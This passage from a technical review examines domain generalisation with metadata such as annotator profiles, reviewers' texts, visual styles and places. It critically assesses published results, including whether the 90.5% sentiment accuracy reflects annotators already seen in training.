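| Pooled ERM | 46.7% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
| Adaptive risk minimisation | 47.9% | 54.1% | 14.7% |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% | 4.5% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% | 11.6% |

On FMoW, LADDER beat pooled ERM by 3.5 points, and by 3.0 points with equal weights. Equal weights don't depend on the new domain, so most of the gain came from the encoders and from averaging many heads. The result is therefore weak evidence that domain information helps.

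The iWildCam result is stronger evidence, because weighting by style raised accuracy by 17 points over equal weights. But LADDER's macro F1 was almost the same as pooled ERM's, so most of the extra correct predictions were probably on common species. The weights may mostly be picking out locations with a similar mix of animals. That would still be using domain information, but in a simpler way than adjusting how the classifier interprets each photograph.

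### What the architecture can express

The easiest way to add metadata to an existing classifier is to append it to the features and train a linear layer on both. The score of class $k$ is then

$$s_k(x, m) = w_k \cdot x + v_k \cdot m + b_k.$$

Within one domain, $m$ is fixed, so $v_k \cdot m$ is a constant. The metadata can make a class more or less likely for all of a customer's reviews, but the word weights, $w_k$, are the same for every customer. That constant was enough in the threshold example because the two domains differed only in their cut-off.

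Adding a constant is also enough for label shift, where Anna's and Ben's log-odds differ by the same amount after either phrase. In the posterior-drift example, the two phrases need different adjustments to get the probabilities right, but a constant can still produce the best labels if it lowers Ben's score for "works fine" below zero.

A constant fails when domains disagree in both directions. Suppose the two equal groups of annotators dispute 30% of sentences, and that the first group finds half of these offensive and the second group finds the other half offensive. To get the first half right, the layer must add more to the offensive score for the first group than for the second. To get the other half right, it must do the opposite. At best it can satisfy both groups on one half and guess on the other, for an error rate of

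$$0.7 \times 10\% + 0.15 \times 10\% + 0.15 \times 50\% = 16\%.$$

The linear layer's error is halfway between the best pooled classifier's 22% and the best informed classifier's 10%, so it misses half the possible gain even though the metadata identify the group perfectly.

Recovering the rest requires *interactions* between $x$ and $m$. The most direct way to include them is to add a term $x^\top B_k m$ to the score, which changes the weights on $x$ from $w_k$ to $w_k + B_k m$. A hidden layer between the input and the scores can also produce interactions, as can a transformer that takes the sentence and the profile together as input. The product kernel and the weighted heads have them by construction.

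Zhu and colleagues' experiments with frozen language models fit this account. With one of the two models, adding annotator profiles raised accuracy on the sentiment labels from 43.1% to 43.9% for a linear layer, and from 53.9% to 83.4% for a small network with a hidden layer. On product reviews, the linear layer and the small network both reached 73.2% with the metadata. One possible reason is that customers differ mainly in how generous they are overall, which a constant can represent. But the gains on reviews were about one point or less, so this comparison is weak evidence.

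Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of the argument. In their model, the weights on the content features change in proportion to a number $c$ that describes the domain's position. Any classifier that adds a style term to a content term then has an average excess log loss of at least a constant times the variance of $c$ between domains, however much data it has. They use this to argue for weighted heads. But the theorem doesn't rule out using a network with a hidden layer instead, and their only comparison of LADDER with a classifier that takes content and style together was in simulations.

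Interactions add many parameters. If the input and the metadata are each lists of 768 numbers, as BERT would produce, $v_k$ has 768 entries and $B_k$ has about 590,000. Both must be learned from training data that contain only one value of $m$ per domain.

### When unlabelled inputs are enough

A sample of unlabelled inputs is attractive as metadata because the shop usually has one already. Lemma 9 in the 2021 paper by Blanchard and colleagues shows that this sample is the only domain information a classifier needs if some function $F$ maps each domain's $P(X)$ to its $P(Y|X)$.

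Label shift gives an example of $F$ in which the shop can work out a new customer's whole labelling rule from her reviews, without seeing any of her ratings. Customers write "works fine" in 90% of their high-mark reviews and 20% of their low-mark ones. If the phrase appears in a share $q$ of the new customer's reviews, her share of high marks must be $(q - 0.2)/0.7$. For $q = 70\%$ this is about 71%, and Bayes' rule then gives a 92% chance of a high mark after "works fine" and 24% after "broke in a week".

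A finite sample gives only an estimate of $q$. The best guess after "works fine" is a high mark if $q$ exceeds about 33%, but Ben's true share is 27%. In about 28% of random samples of 20 of his reviews, the phrase appears in seven or more, which would lead to the wrong guess. With 200 reviews, the chance of this mistake falls below 4%.

But if two annotators label the same sentences, their input distributions are identical and no function $F$ can separate them. In the example with two groups, adding unlabelled sentences leaves the error rate at 22%, and only other information, such as a profile or a few labels, can reduce it. So it makes sense that Zhu and colleagues used profiles for annotators, who rate sentences that other people wrote, and unlabelled text for customers, who write their own reviews.

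*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* covers the cases in between. Let $S$ be a sample of unlabelled inputs from domain $D$. The sample improves the best possible log loss exactly when $I(S; Y \mid X) > 0$, and the paper proves that this requires two other conditions:

- **The sample helps identify the domain:** $I(D; S \mid X) > 0$. This fails if a single input already reveals the domain, and also if all domains have the same inputs.
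- **The domain helps predict the label:** $I(Y; D \mid X) > 0$. This fails under covariate shift.

If the sample identifies the domain with certainty, the second condition guarantees a benefit. Otherwise, even both conditions together don't guarantee one. Suppose a sample of a customer's writing reveals her country but not how strictly she rates, and strictness is unrelated to country. The sample then helps identify her, and knowing who she is helps predict her ratings, but the sample doesn't help predict them.

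Both conditions can be tested on the training domains, where the domain labels are available. One pair of networks predicts the domain, with and without the sample, and another pair predicts the label, with and without the true domain. On PACS, one image was enough to identify the style almost perfectly, so the first condition failed. On Office-Home, more images helped identify the style, but even knowing the true style didn't help recognise the objects. As expected, classifiers given a sample of images did no better than ordinary ones on either dataset. These tests can mislead if the networks are too simple, like the linear classifier in the threshold example.

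### How many domains are needed

With few training domains, a learner can easily mistake a coincidence for a relation between metadata and labelling rule. Suppose the training annotators belong to two groups, and their profiles also list twelve yes-or-no attributes set by independent coin tosses. With four training annotators, there is an 80% chance that at least one of these attributes separates the two groups perfectly. With six annotators the chance is 32%, and with ten it is 2%.

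The number of domains needed also depends on how many ways domains can differ. For LADDER, Jiang and colleagues bound the error in the estimated labelling rule by several terms, one of which is of order

$$\Big(\frac{K}{N}\Big)^{1/r},$$

where $K$ is the number of heads the method combines, $N$ is the number of training domains and $r$ is the dimension of the space in which the domains vary. This term reflects how far the new domain is from its nearest neighbours in training. If customers vary only in strictness, then $r = 1$ and twice as many customers halve the term. With $r = 5$, halving it takes 32 times as many. A method that assumes a simpler relation between metadata and rule can need far fewer domains, if the assumption is right.

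Even a classifier that ignores metadata needs many domains when the rules vary. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* proves this with a case in which each domain assigns its own labels to the same $q$ inputs, and the learner has to find the usual label of each. Unlimited data from one domain amount to a single vote per input. If the two labels' shares of the votes differ by at least $h$ for every input, the excess error of any algorithm in the worst case is at least

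$$c \,\min\left\{\frac{q - 1}{N h},\; \sqrt{\frac{q - 1}{N}}\right\}$$

for some constant $c$, as long as $N$ is large enough and the model class can fit all $q$ inputs. With 101 inputs and a 75–25 split of the votes, $h$ is 0.5, and reducing the bound to 5% takes about 4,000 domains if $c$ is 1. With a split closer than 52.5 to 47.5, it takes 40,000. The constant could change these numbers a lot, but not how they grow as the target error shrinks.

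Most benchmarks have far fewer domains, including all of DomainBed's. The paper's counts for WILDS range from 5 hospitals in Camelyon17 to about 120,000 groups of molecules in a chemistry dataset, with 323 camera locations in iWildCam.

The paper also includes an experiment with up to 192 versions of Colored MNIST, each with a different relation between colour and label. In the test domain, colour carries no information, and random label errors limit accuracy to 75%. Pooled ERM scored 67.0% with 4 training domains, 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192, so most of the gain came between 4 and 10 domains. The experiment is an easy case because the domains differ in only one respect.

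*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Cynthia Dwork, Lunjia Hu and Han Shao, 2025) has a different goal, which is to learn a single classifier with reasonably low error on every domain in a family, including the unseen ones. It defines a *domain shattering dimension* for a class of classifiers and shows that this dimension determines how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs. The dimension is closely linked to the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, so any class that can be learned from ordinary data with a single distribution can also be learned in this setting.

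This is more encouraging than the lower bound, but it helps only if a good shared classifier exists, and none exists for the two groups of annotators.

Zheng (2026) claims in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* that the number of examples needed per domain falls as the number of domains grows, down to a fixed minimum. But Zheng wrongly assumes in the proof that one classifier trained on all domains fits them at least as well as separate classifiers trained on each, when the reverse is true. In the two-group example, the bound implies that the gap between the pooled classifier and the groups' own best classifiers shrinks to zero with enough data, but the gap stays at 12 points.

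### When metadata is missing

Some new customers will have no profile and no other reviews. A classifier trained only with profiles has not learned to handle a missing one, so its predictions for these customers may be arbitrary.

Filling in a default profile is risky too. Suppose the two groups make up 80% and 20% of the annotators and the profile always identifies the group. If the default describes the smaller group, the classifier applies the wrong rule to 80% of the annotators. Its error rate is then 29.2%, about twice the 14.8% of a classifier trained without metadata.

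A safer option is to average the informed classifier's probabilities over the profiles the annotator might have, weighted by how likely each profile is given the text. This gives the pooled posterior, so if the probabilities are accurate, the error rate is the pooled 14.8%. It requires estimating those weights and making one prediction per profile.

Alternatively, the shop can replace the profile with the word "unknown" in a random subset of the training examples. The classifier then learns the pooled posterior for unknown profiles and the posterior given the profile for the rest. But if strict customers are more likely to withhold their age, a missing age is evidence that a customer is strict. The shop should then keep the real blanks in the training data, because a classifier trained on randomly inserted blanks would treat a missing age as uninformative.

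Zhu and colleagues suggest using unlabelled inputs when metadata is missing. That could work for customers who have written other reviews, if the classifier was also trained with such samples. Unlabelled inputs can't replace the profiles of annotators who all label the same sentences.

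## Evidence from language: annotators and reviewers

Zhu and colleagues tested domain-informed training on two language datasets in *Domain Generalization*. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5% with annotators' profiles as metadata, and from 72.2% to 73.4% with reviewers' own unlabelled text. These gains are hard to compare because the test reviewers did not appear in the classifier's training data, while the test annotators almost certainly did.

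### The annotator experiment

The ratings come from *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz and colleagues, 2018). 1,481 people rated short texts on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with four or five rating most texts. The training texts are tweets, and the test texts come from blog posts about ageing. Each annotator is a domain. Zhu and colleagues describe the training set as 59,235 sentences labelled by 1,481 annotators, and the test set as 1,419 sentences labelled by 878.

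They put disagreement between annotators at about 40% but don't define the figure. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that only 892 of about 14,000 texts got the same rating from everyone. About 6,700 got two different ratings, 5,700 got three, 809 four and 10 five.

These counts limit what any text-only classifier can achieve. It gives one answer per text, so each additional rating that a text received means at least one miss. Over the dataset's 60,654 individual ratings, its accuracy can be at most

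$$1 - \frac{6{,}700 \times 1 + 5{,}700 \times 2 + 809 \times 3 + 10 \times 4}{60{,}654} \approx 66\%.$$

The limit for the test texts alone may be somewhat different.

For domain-informed ERM, Zhu and colleagues added a twelve-field profile of the annotator to each sentence: age, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, where they grew up, where they live now, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender. They fine-tuned BERT on the combined text. The table compares the result with other methods.

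| Method | What it knows about the annotator | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | Nothing | 49.1% ± 0.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, DRO, CORAL | Nothing | 48.1% to 49.1% |
| D3G (weighted heads) | Profile | 54.2% |
| Annotator embeddings | Identity and other ratings | 64.6% ± 0.8 |
| Domain-informed ERM | Profile | 90.5% ± 0.2 |

The annotator embeddings are Deng and colleagues' method.

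Zhu and colleagues also froze two language models that other researchers had tuned for sentiment and trained only a small classifier on the models' features.

| Frozen model | Classifier | Text only | With profile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Linear | 45.9% | 46.4% | 0.6 points |
| DistilBERT | Small neural network | 55.1% | 78.5% | 23.4 points |
| Multilingual BERT | Linear | 43.1% | 43.9% | 0.9 points |
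| Multilingual BERT | Small neural network | 53.9% | 83.4% | 29.5 points |

The best text-only result here is 55.1%, six points above the fine-tuned pooled classifier's 49.1%. Pooling can therefore do better on this dataset than that classifier did, and a fairer estimate of the gain from profiles is 35 points instead of 41.

### Were the test annotators new?

A test of domain generalisation needs annotators who are absent from the training data. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether their test annotators also appear in the training data, and no other source settles the question, but the published counts leave little doubt that they do.

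Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset in *Beyond Demographics* and counted 14,071 texts, 60,654 ratings and 1,481 annotators. The 59,235 training sentences and 1,419 test sentences add up to 60,654, so these "sentences" must be individual ratings. If the whole dataset has 1,481 annotators, all of whom appear in training, the 878 test annotators must also appear there.

The size of the test set supports the same conclusion. Annotators in this dataset rated about 41 texts each, so holding out every rating from 878 of them would have produced a test set of about 36,000 ratings. The actual test set has 1,419, or 1.6 per person, so the other 39 or so ratings from each person must be in the training data.

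Deng and colleagues got their 64.6% on a split of the same size, and they state that the same annotators appear on both sides of it, so this too is a result for known annotators. (Deng is also a co-author of *Domain Generalization*.)

The method learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each annotator and each possible rating. Along with each text, BERT receives the annotator's embedding and the average of the embeddings for the ratings that person gave to other texts. In one example, four people rated a sentence about age discrimination as somewhat negative, neutral, very negative and very negative. The text-only classifier predicted "somewhat negative" for all four and was right once, while the classifier with embeddings was right three times.

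To test on new annotators, Deng and colleagues also trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the other 30%. The table shows BERT's accuracy on five datasets, with the best of their three kinds of embedding for each dataset.

| Task | Annotators | Known annotators: text only | Known annotators: embeddings | New annotators: text only | New annotators: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 75.1% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
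| Emotions | 82 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Which text is funnier | 1,059 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| What a text implies | 496 | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Sentiment (Díaz and colleagues) | 1,481 | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

On the sentiment data, embeddings raise the score by 17.5 points for known annotators and lower it by 3 points for new ones. The drop is unsurprising, because an embedding only identifies an annotator, like a one-hot code. A profile could in principle do better, since it describes people the classifier has never seen. But if it also uniquely identifies people the classifier *has* seen, we can't tell from a test on known annotators whether the description or the identification produced the gain.

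### Does a profile identify a person?

Orlikowski and colleagues grouped annotators by age bracket, gender, race and education, but these four fields are not enough to identify most people in the dataset. The most common profile, a white woman in her fifties with some college education, belonged to 86 people. Fewer than 86 annotators, under 6% of the total, had a profile that no one else shared.

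Using all twelve fields could make many more profiles unique. Suppose the other eight fields each had only two equally common values and were independent of one another. They would give 256 combinations, and about 72% of those 86 women would have a profile that none of the others shared. Real fields such as income and region have more than two values, which makes profiles more distinctive, but they are also correlated and some values are more common than others, which makes profiles less distinctive. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many of their profiles are unique.

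The results with frozen models also suggest that the profiles work as identifiers. Annotators have strong habits. Deng and colleagues found that always predicting a person's own most common rating, without reading the text, is right 49.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always predicting the most common rating overall. A linear layer can represent such habits by adding a constant to each rating's score. If habits followed simply from demographics, profiles should therefore have helped the linear layer noticeably, but they added less than one point.

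A network with a hidden layer gained 23 to 30 points. It can learn a separate rule for each profile in the training data, but it can also learn interactions between the sentence and the profile, which the linear layer cannot, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving each annotator someone else's profile and keeping that assignment the same in training and testing. The classifier's accuracy should fall if it relies on what the profiles describe, but will stay the same if it uses them only to tell people apart.

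### Is 90.5% plausible even for known annotators?

The figure is surprisingly high even if every profile identifies its annotator. In theory, the best classifier given the annotator's identity is at least as accurate as the best one given only the profile. Yet the embeddings, which identify the annotator, scored 26 points lower with the same language model. They reached only 69.8% even with a bigger model, DeBERTa V3 large.

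Differences in training may explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, and Deng and colleagues for three, with a learning rate one fifth as high. When Deng and colleagues simply put an annotator's ID number in front of the text, BERT's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 39.2%, so it had clearly not learned to use the number. Orlikowski and colleagues got large improvements from ID numbers with a much larger model, but they describe their best models as far from perfect.

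An accuracy of 90.5% would also mean that the sentence and the profile almost determine the rating, so very little of the disagreement could come from people hesitating between two neighbouring points on the scale. That is possible, but it is a strong claim about ratings such as "somewhat positive". Otherwise, something in the data or the split makes the test easier than it looks.

The 90.5% result therefore needs to be replicated with ID numbers in place of profiles, and with annotators not seen in training. Until then, it is at most evidence that individual annotators differ in consistent ways, which the embeddings and the 49.5% from habits alone already suggest. It is weak evidence of how much a profile helps with a new annotator.

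### Demographics and new annotators

Orlikowski and colleagues tested new annotators directly. They combined five datasets, in which people rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations, and the sentiment of the texts from Díaz and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on four kinds of input:

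- the text alone
- the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text with an ID number
- the text with both

They trained each version 30 times on each dataset, using two ways of splitting the data. One split tested the models on new texts labeled by annotators seen in training, and the other tested them on new annotators. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives each point on the rating scale equal weight.

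With known annotators, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. With new annotators, no version did appreciably better than the text alone. This was to be expected for ID numbers, but not for demographics.

To find out why demographics had helped with known annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose four-field profile was unique with people whose profile was common. The gains were largest for the unique profiles, and the common ones showed no consistent gain. The model was apparently using a rare profile to identify the individual annotator. If it had learned how, say, white women in their fifties rate texts, the common profiles should have benefited most, since they have the most training data. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention an alternative explanation,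 that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that influence their ratings more strongly.

This is the best available evidence on whether the gain in the annotator experiment would carry over to new people, and it suggests that most of it would not. The sentiment training data covered 1,036 annotators, so a shortage of domains is not an obvious explanation. It might be one for the safety data, which had only 86 training annotators. But the profiles lacked eight of the twelve fields that Zhu and colleagues used, including politics, and all the annotators lived in the United States. Longer profiles or a more varied population might give better results.

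Orlikowski and colleagues also checked where knowing the annotator helps. They split the texts at the median level of disagreement and measured how far the predicted ratings were from the actual ones. Annotator ID numbers brought the predictions closest to the actual ratings on the texts with more disagreement and changed little on the others. The theorems imply the same pattern, since domain information can improve accuracy only where it changes the best guess.

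### Other studies of demographics

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that demographics add nothing once a model is given the annotator's identity. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group average. The newer study also tested combinations of attributes, which the 2023 study did not, and reached the same result.

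Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite in *When the Majority Is Wrong* (2023). Orlikowski and colleagues report that, in that study, adding demographics to a text-only model improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding ID numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain the conflict. One such difference could be the number of ratings per person. A model can learn little from an ID number with only a few ratings, but it can learn more from the combined ratings of people who share a demographic profile.

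Demographics may also matter more for some texts than for others. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, effects seem strongest when the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic comments. If so, annotators' ages should matter more for blog posts about ageing. But the ten most common profiles in the sentiment data are all of people aged 50 to 79, so there is less variation in age to learn from.

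Deng and colleagues report a hint of a demographic pattern in the same data. They sorted annotators into five clusters by the embeddings of their ratings, and the most common demographic features differed between clusters. This is weak evidence, because with so many features some differences will appear by chance, and the clusters do not show that a new person's profile predicts their ratings.

Many studies find statistically significant differences between demographic groups, but profiles can still fail to improve accuracy. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 men and 70% of 1,000 women call a comment offensive. The difference is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But "offensive" is the best guess for both groups, so knowing the annotator's gender doesn't improve accuracy.

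Better metadata might help more than a better model. In one study of sexism and misogyny, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics, though they had only 600 training examples. For the online shop, this would mean asking a new customer how often she gives five stars instead of asking her age.

An average gain can also hide losses for particular groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) is about whom such prompting helps and whom it hurts.

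### The Amazon reviews

The second experiment does test on new people. The WILDS version of the Amazon data has 245,502 training reviews by 1,252 reviewers and 100,050 test reviews by 1,334 other reviewers. For each review, domain-informed ERM also received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings.

Posterior drift is harder to observe among reviewers than among annotators. Several annotators rate the same sentence, so their disagreements are visible, even if some are noise, whereas each review has one author and one rating. Zhu and colleagues assume that reviewers attach different ratings to the same words, which is plausible, but they do not measure it.

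The table shows average accuracy and the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, who is harder to predict than 90% of the others. The first five rows are results Zhu and colleagues quote from the public WILDS leaderboard. The last three are their own results with nomic-embed, a language model with a longer context window.

| Method | Language model | Average accuracy | 10th percentile |
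|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | DistilBERT | 72.0% ± 0.1 | 54.2% ± 0.8 |
| CORAL | DistilBERT | 71.1% ± 0.3 | 52.9% ± 0.8 |
| LISA | DistilBERT | 70.7% ± 0.3 | 54.7% ± 0.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | DistilBERT | 70.3% ± 0.6 | 52.4% ± 0.8 |
| DRO | DistilBERT | 70.0% ± 0.5 | 53.3% ± 0.8 |
| Pooled ERM | nomic-embed | 72.2% ± 1.1 | 55.1% ± 0.8 |
| D3G | nomic-embed | 71.8% ± 0.1 | 54.7% ± 0.0 |
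| Domain-informed ERM | nomic-embed | 73.4% ± 0.1 | 56.4% ± 0.8 |

The four specialised methods on the leaderboard all have lower average accuracy than pooled ERM. This is consistent with the ceiling on domain-blind methods, but it isn't evidence for or against posterior drift. Only LISA, which augments the training data, beats pooled ERM at the 10th percentile, by half a point.

Zhu and colleagues point out that domain-informed ERM exceeds the best leaderboard result at the 10th percentile. But their pooled classifier also exceeds it, at 55.1%, which suggests that the language model accounts for part of that lead. The fair comparison is between the two classifiers that use nomic-embed.

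### How large is the gain on reviews?

The average gain between those two is 1.2 points, about the same as the pooled classifier's spread of 1.1 over three runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.2, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about −1.5 to 3.9 points. Three runs are too few to establish a gain of this size.

A single bad run could account for much of the gain. For example, pooled accuracies of 72.8%, 72.8% and 70.9% would give the reported average and spread, and the gain over a typical run would be only 0.6 points. The leaderboard's pooled classifier varied by 0.1 points, so a spread of 1.1 is unusually large for this dataset.

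The gain at the 10th percentile is 1.3 points. The test set averages exactly 75 reviews per reviewer. If every reviewer has 75, one more correct rating raises a reviewer's accuracy by 1.33 points, so the gain amounts to one rating. The reported figures match 41, 41 and 42 correct ratings in the pooled classifier's three runs and 42, 42 and 43 in the informed classifier's. The p-value is about 0.1.

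The experiments with frozen language models, which used a simple average of the reviewer's texts as metadata, point in the same direction.

| Frozen model | Classifier | Text only | With reviewer's other texts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Linear | 67.4% | 68.2% | 0.8 points |
| DistilBERT | Small neural network | 67.6% | 68.3% | 0.7 points |
| Multilingual BERT | Linear | 72.1% | 73.2% | 1.1 points |
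| Multilingual BERT | Small neural network | 73.0% | 73.2% | 0.2 points |

All four gains are positive, so a small benefit is more likely than none, although the comparisons are not independent because they share the same test reviewers. The gain is smallest for the strongest text-only classifier. With multilingual BERT, replacing the linear layer with a small network without metadata gained 0.9 points, nearly as much as adding metadata to the linear layer. Some of the benefit of metadata may therefore come from compensating for a model that is too simple, as in the threshold example.

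### Why the gain might be small

The classifier's accuracy varies more between reviewers than chance would explain. If it had the same 72% chance of being right for every reviewer, the 10th percentile of reviewer accuracy would be about 66% with 75 reviews each, but it is about 55%. This doesn't prove posterior drift. Some reviewers may use the stars in an unusual way, and knowing the reviewer would help with those. Others may mostly write lukewarm reviews, which are hard to rate whoever wrote them, so knowing the reviewer wouldn't help.

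Even if reviewers follow quite different rules, their unlabelled text may not reveal those rules. A strict customer who buys good products and a generous one who buys mediocre products can write much the same reviews. There is some reason to expect text to be more informative than a demographic profile. A 2024 study by Soni and others, cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found that an author's own text was more useful for classifying documents than the author's attributes. But demographics helped so little with new annotators that text could be more useful and still not help much.

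Alternatively, the information may be there and the classifier failed to use it. Zhu and colleagues trained it for only two passes through the data, and the input length limit may have cut off the endings of long reviews.

One could test these explanations by giving the classifier the star ratings of the reviewer's 20 other reviews as well as their text. This would no longer be domain generalisation, but it would show how much knowing a reviewer's rating habits improves accuracy. If accuracy rose sharply, reviewers would differ in ways that their unlabelled text doesn't reveal or that the classifier fails to extract from it. If accuracy hardly changed, the most likely explanation would be that most reviewers give similar ratings for similar words, in which case pooled training would already be close to the best possible on this dataset.

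## Evidence from images: visual style and place

One rule should fit all four styles in PACS, so the dataset is well suited to testing the theory's other claim, that domain information adds little when the best rule is shared. In wildlife photographs and satellite images, however, the best guess about an unclear animal or building can depend on where it is.

### The PACS experiment

Zhu and colleagues used nine pretrained image networks with fixed weights, from three families: CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Each network turned an image into a list of features. A language model, DistilBERT, produced a second list from a short text naming the style: "a photo", "an oil painting", "a colorful cartoon" or "a pencil sketch". The pooled classifier was a linear layer on the image features, and the informed classifier was a linear layer on both lists. As in DomainBed, Zhu and colleagues held out each style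 in turn.

The table shows average accuracy over the four test styles, and splits the gain into photographs and the other three styles.

| Image network | Pooled | Style named | Gain | Gain on photos | Average gain on the other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 96.7% | 96.8% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
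| DINOv2 small | 87.6% | 89.0% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 base | 93.8% | 94.1% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DINOv2 large | 96.1% | 96.3% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3 small | 91.7% | 93.3% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| DINOv3 base | 91.3% | 94.0% | 2.7 | 11.2 | −0.1 |
| DINOv3 large | 95.4% | 96.2% | 0.8 | 3.5 | −0.1 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the gain from metadata shrinks as the networks grow, which is consistent with Proposition 2, that metadata matters less for richer model classes. CLIP and DINOv2 fit this pattern, but DINOv3's base network gains more than its small one.

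Photographs account for about four fifths of the total gain over the nine networks. The trend is clearer without them, with the weakest network in each family gaining between 0.5 and 1.2 points and the others almost nothing. The exception in the DINOv3 family comes from the base network, where the pooled classifier labelled a strangely low 79.6% of photographs correctly, compared with 94.3% for the small network and 92.3% for the large one. Naming the style raised the base network's accuracy to 90.8%, still below the small network's accuracy without it.

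Larger networks also leave fewer errors to correct. Telling the classifier the style removed 11%, 6% and 7% of the pooled classifier's errors for the three sizes of DINOv2, and 20%, 31% and 17% for DINOv3. Measured this way, the benefit shows little sign of a steady decline after the smallest network. Zhu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier throughout, while the quality and number of the features changed, so their experiment tests a proposition about richer classifiers only indirectly.

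### What three training styles can teach

When the test style is photographs, the classifier is trained on three descriptions, none of which is "a photo". Since the classifier is linear, the description only adds a constant $v_k \cdot m$ to the score of each class $k$, and every test photograph gets the same seven constants.

With the usual training settings, $v_k$ is a weighted sum of DistilBERT's features for the three training descriptions, so the constants for photographs, $v_k \cdot m$, depend on how similar those features are to the features for "a photo". The training data contain no evidence that this similarity is relevant to recognising objects in photographs.

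Naming the style could still help in two ways. First, it could improve training. If houses are common among the paintings and rare among the sketches, a pooled classifier may treat brushwork as evidence of a house. The informed classifier can account for the difference with its constants, and so learn image weights that carry over better to photographs. This benefit doesn't depend on the description given at test time. Second, the constants for photographs may happen to correct a bias in the pooled classifier, such as labelling too many photographs "person".

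Wrongly describing the photographs as "a pencil sketch" would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from training. If it changed a lot, the constants would be responsible, and their success with "a photo" might be luck. The ±0.0 that Zhu and colleagues report doesn't rule out luck, because it shows only that refitting the classifier gives the same answer. There are only four test styles, and all nine networks share them.

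The small gains for the best networks on PACS are consistent with the theory, but PACS gives almost no evidence that a classifier can learn what a style description means.

### Label frequencies and changed readings

With place as the domain, there are many more domains to learn from, and there is a better reason to expect the best label to change. For two possible labels $y$ and $y'$ of an image $x$ in place $d$, Bayes' rule gives

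$$\log\frac{P(y \mid x, d)}{P(y' \mid x, d)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid y, d)}{P(x \mid y', d)} + \log\frac{P(y \mid d)}{P(y' \mid d)}.$$

The last term depends only on how common the labels are in that place. Suppose each of two toad species looks the same in both places, and a blurred photograph fits the first species twice as well as the second. Where the two are equally common, the first is the better guess, with a probability of 67%. Where the second is four times as common, the odds of the first against the second are 2 to 4, so the second is the better guess, with a probability of 67%.

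The other term changes when the same evidence means something different from place to place. A metal roof may be a sign of wealth in a village where most roofs are thatch, but a sign of poverty in a town where most are concrete. A classifier then has to classify the same roof differently in each place, and the numbers of rich and poor households there would not be enough information to do so.

Places can differ in how often each label occurs or in how an image should be read, and both are posterior drift if the best label for an image changes. Adding a constant to each class's score in each place is enough to correct for label frequencies, but generally not for a changed reading. Comparing methods that can only add such constants with more flexible methods is therefore a rough way to tell the two cases apart.

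### Domain embeddings

In *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021) described each domain by the average of features from its unlabelled images, as Domain2Vec does. They trained these features to tell the domains apart by placing images from the same domain close together, then appended the average to each image's own features. A network with hidden layers made the prediction, so it could represent both kinds of difference.

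On five DomainBed datasets, average accuracy rose from 62.9% with pooled ERM to 64.1% with metadata. The largest gain was on DomainNet, from 41.1% to 43.6%, while accuracy on PACS rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. CORAL averaged 63.8% without any information about the test domain. Zhu and colleagues cite these gains as examples of how metadata can help a limited model even when the domains share the same rule.

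Dubey and colleagues also built two larger datasets. One of these, Geo-YFCC, has 1.1 million photographs from 62 countries, sorted into 1,261 categories. After training on 40 countries, the informed classifier correctly labelled 23.4% of images from 15 new countries, compared with 22.4% for pooled ERM. When the researchers gave the informed classifier the description of a random other country, its accuracy fell to 21.3%. This check, which the PACS experiment lacks, shows that the classifier used the description.

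The experiment can't separate two ways a wrong description could do harm. "Temple" is the most common category in the Cambodian images and a rare one in the American images, so a wrong description would do harm even if the classifier had learned only label frequencies. Temples may also look different in the two countries.

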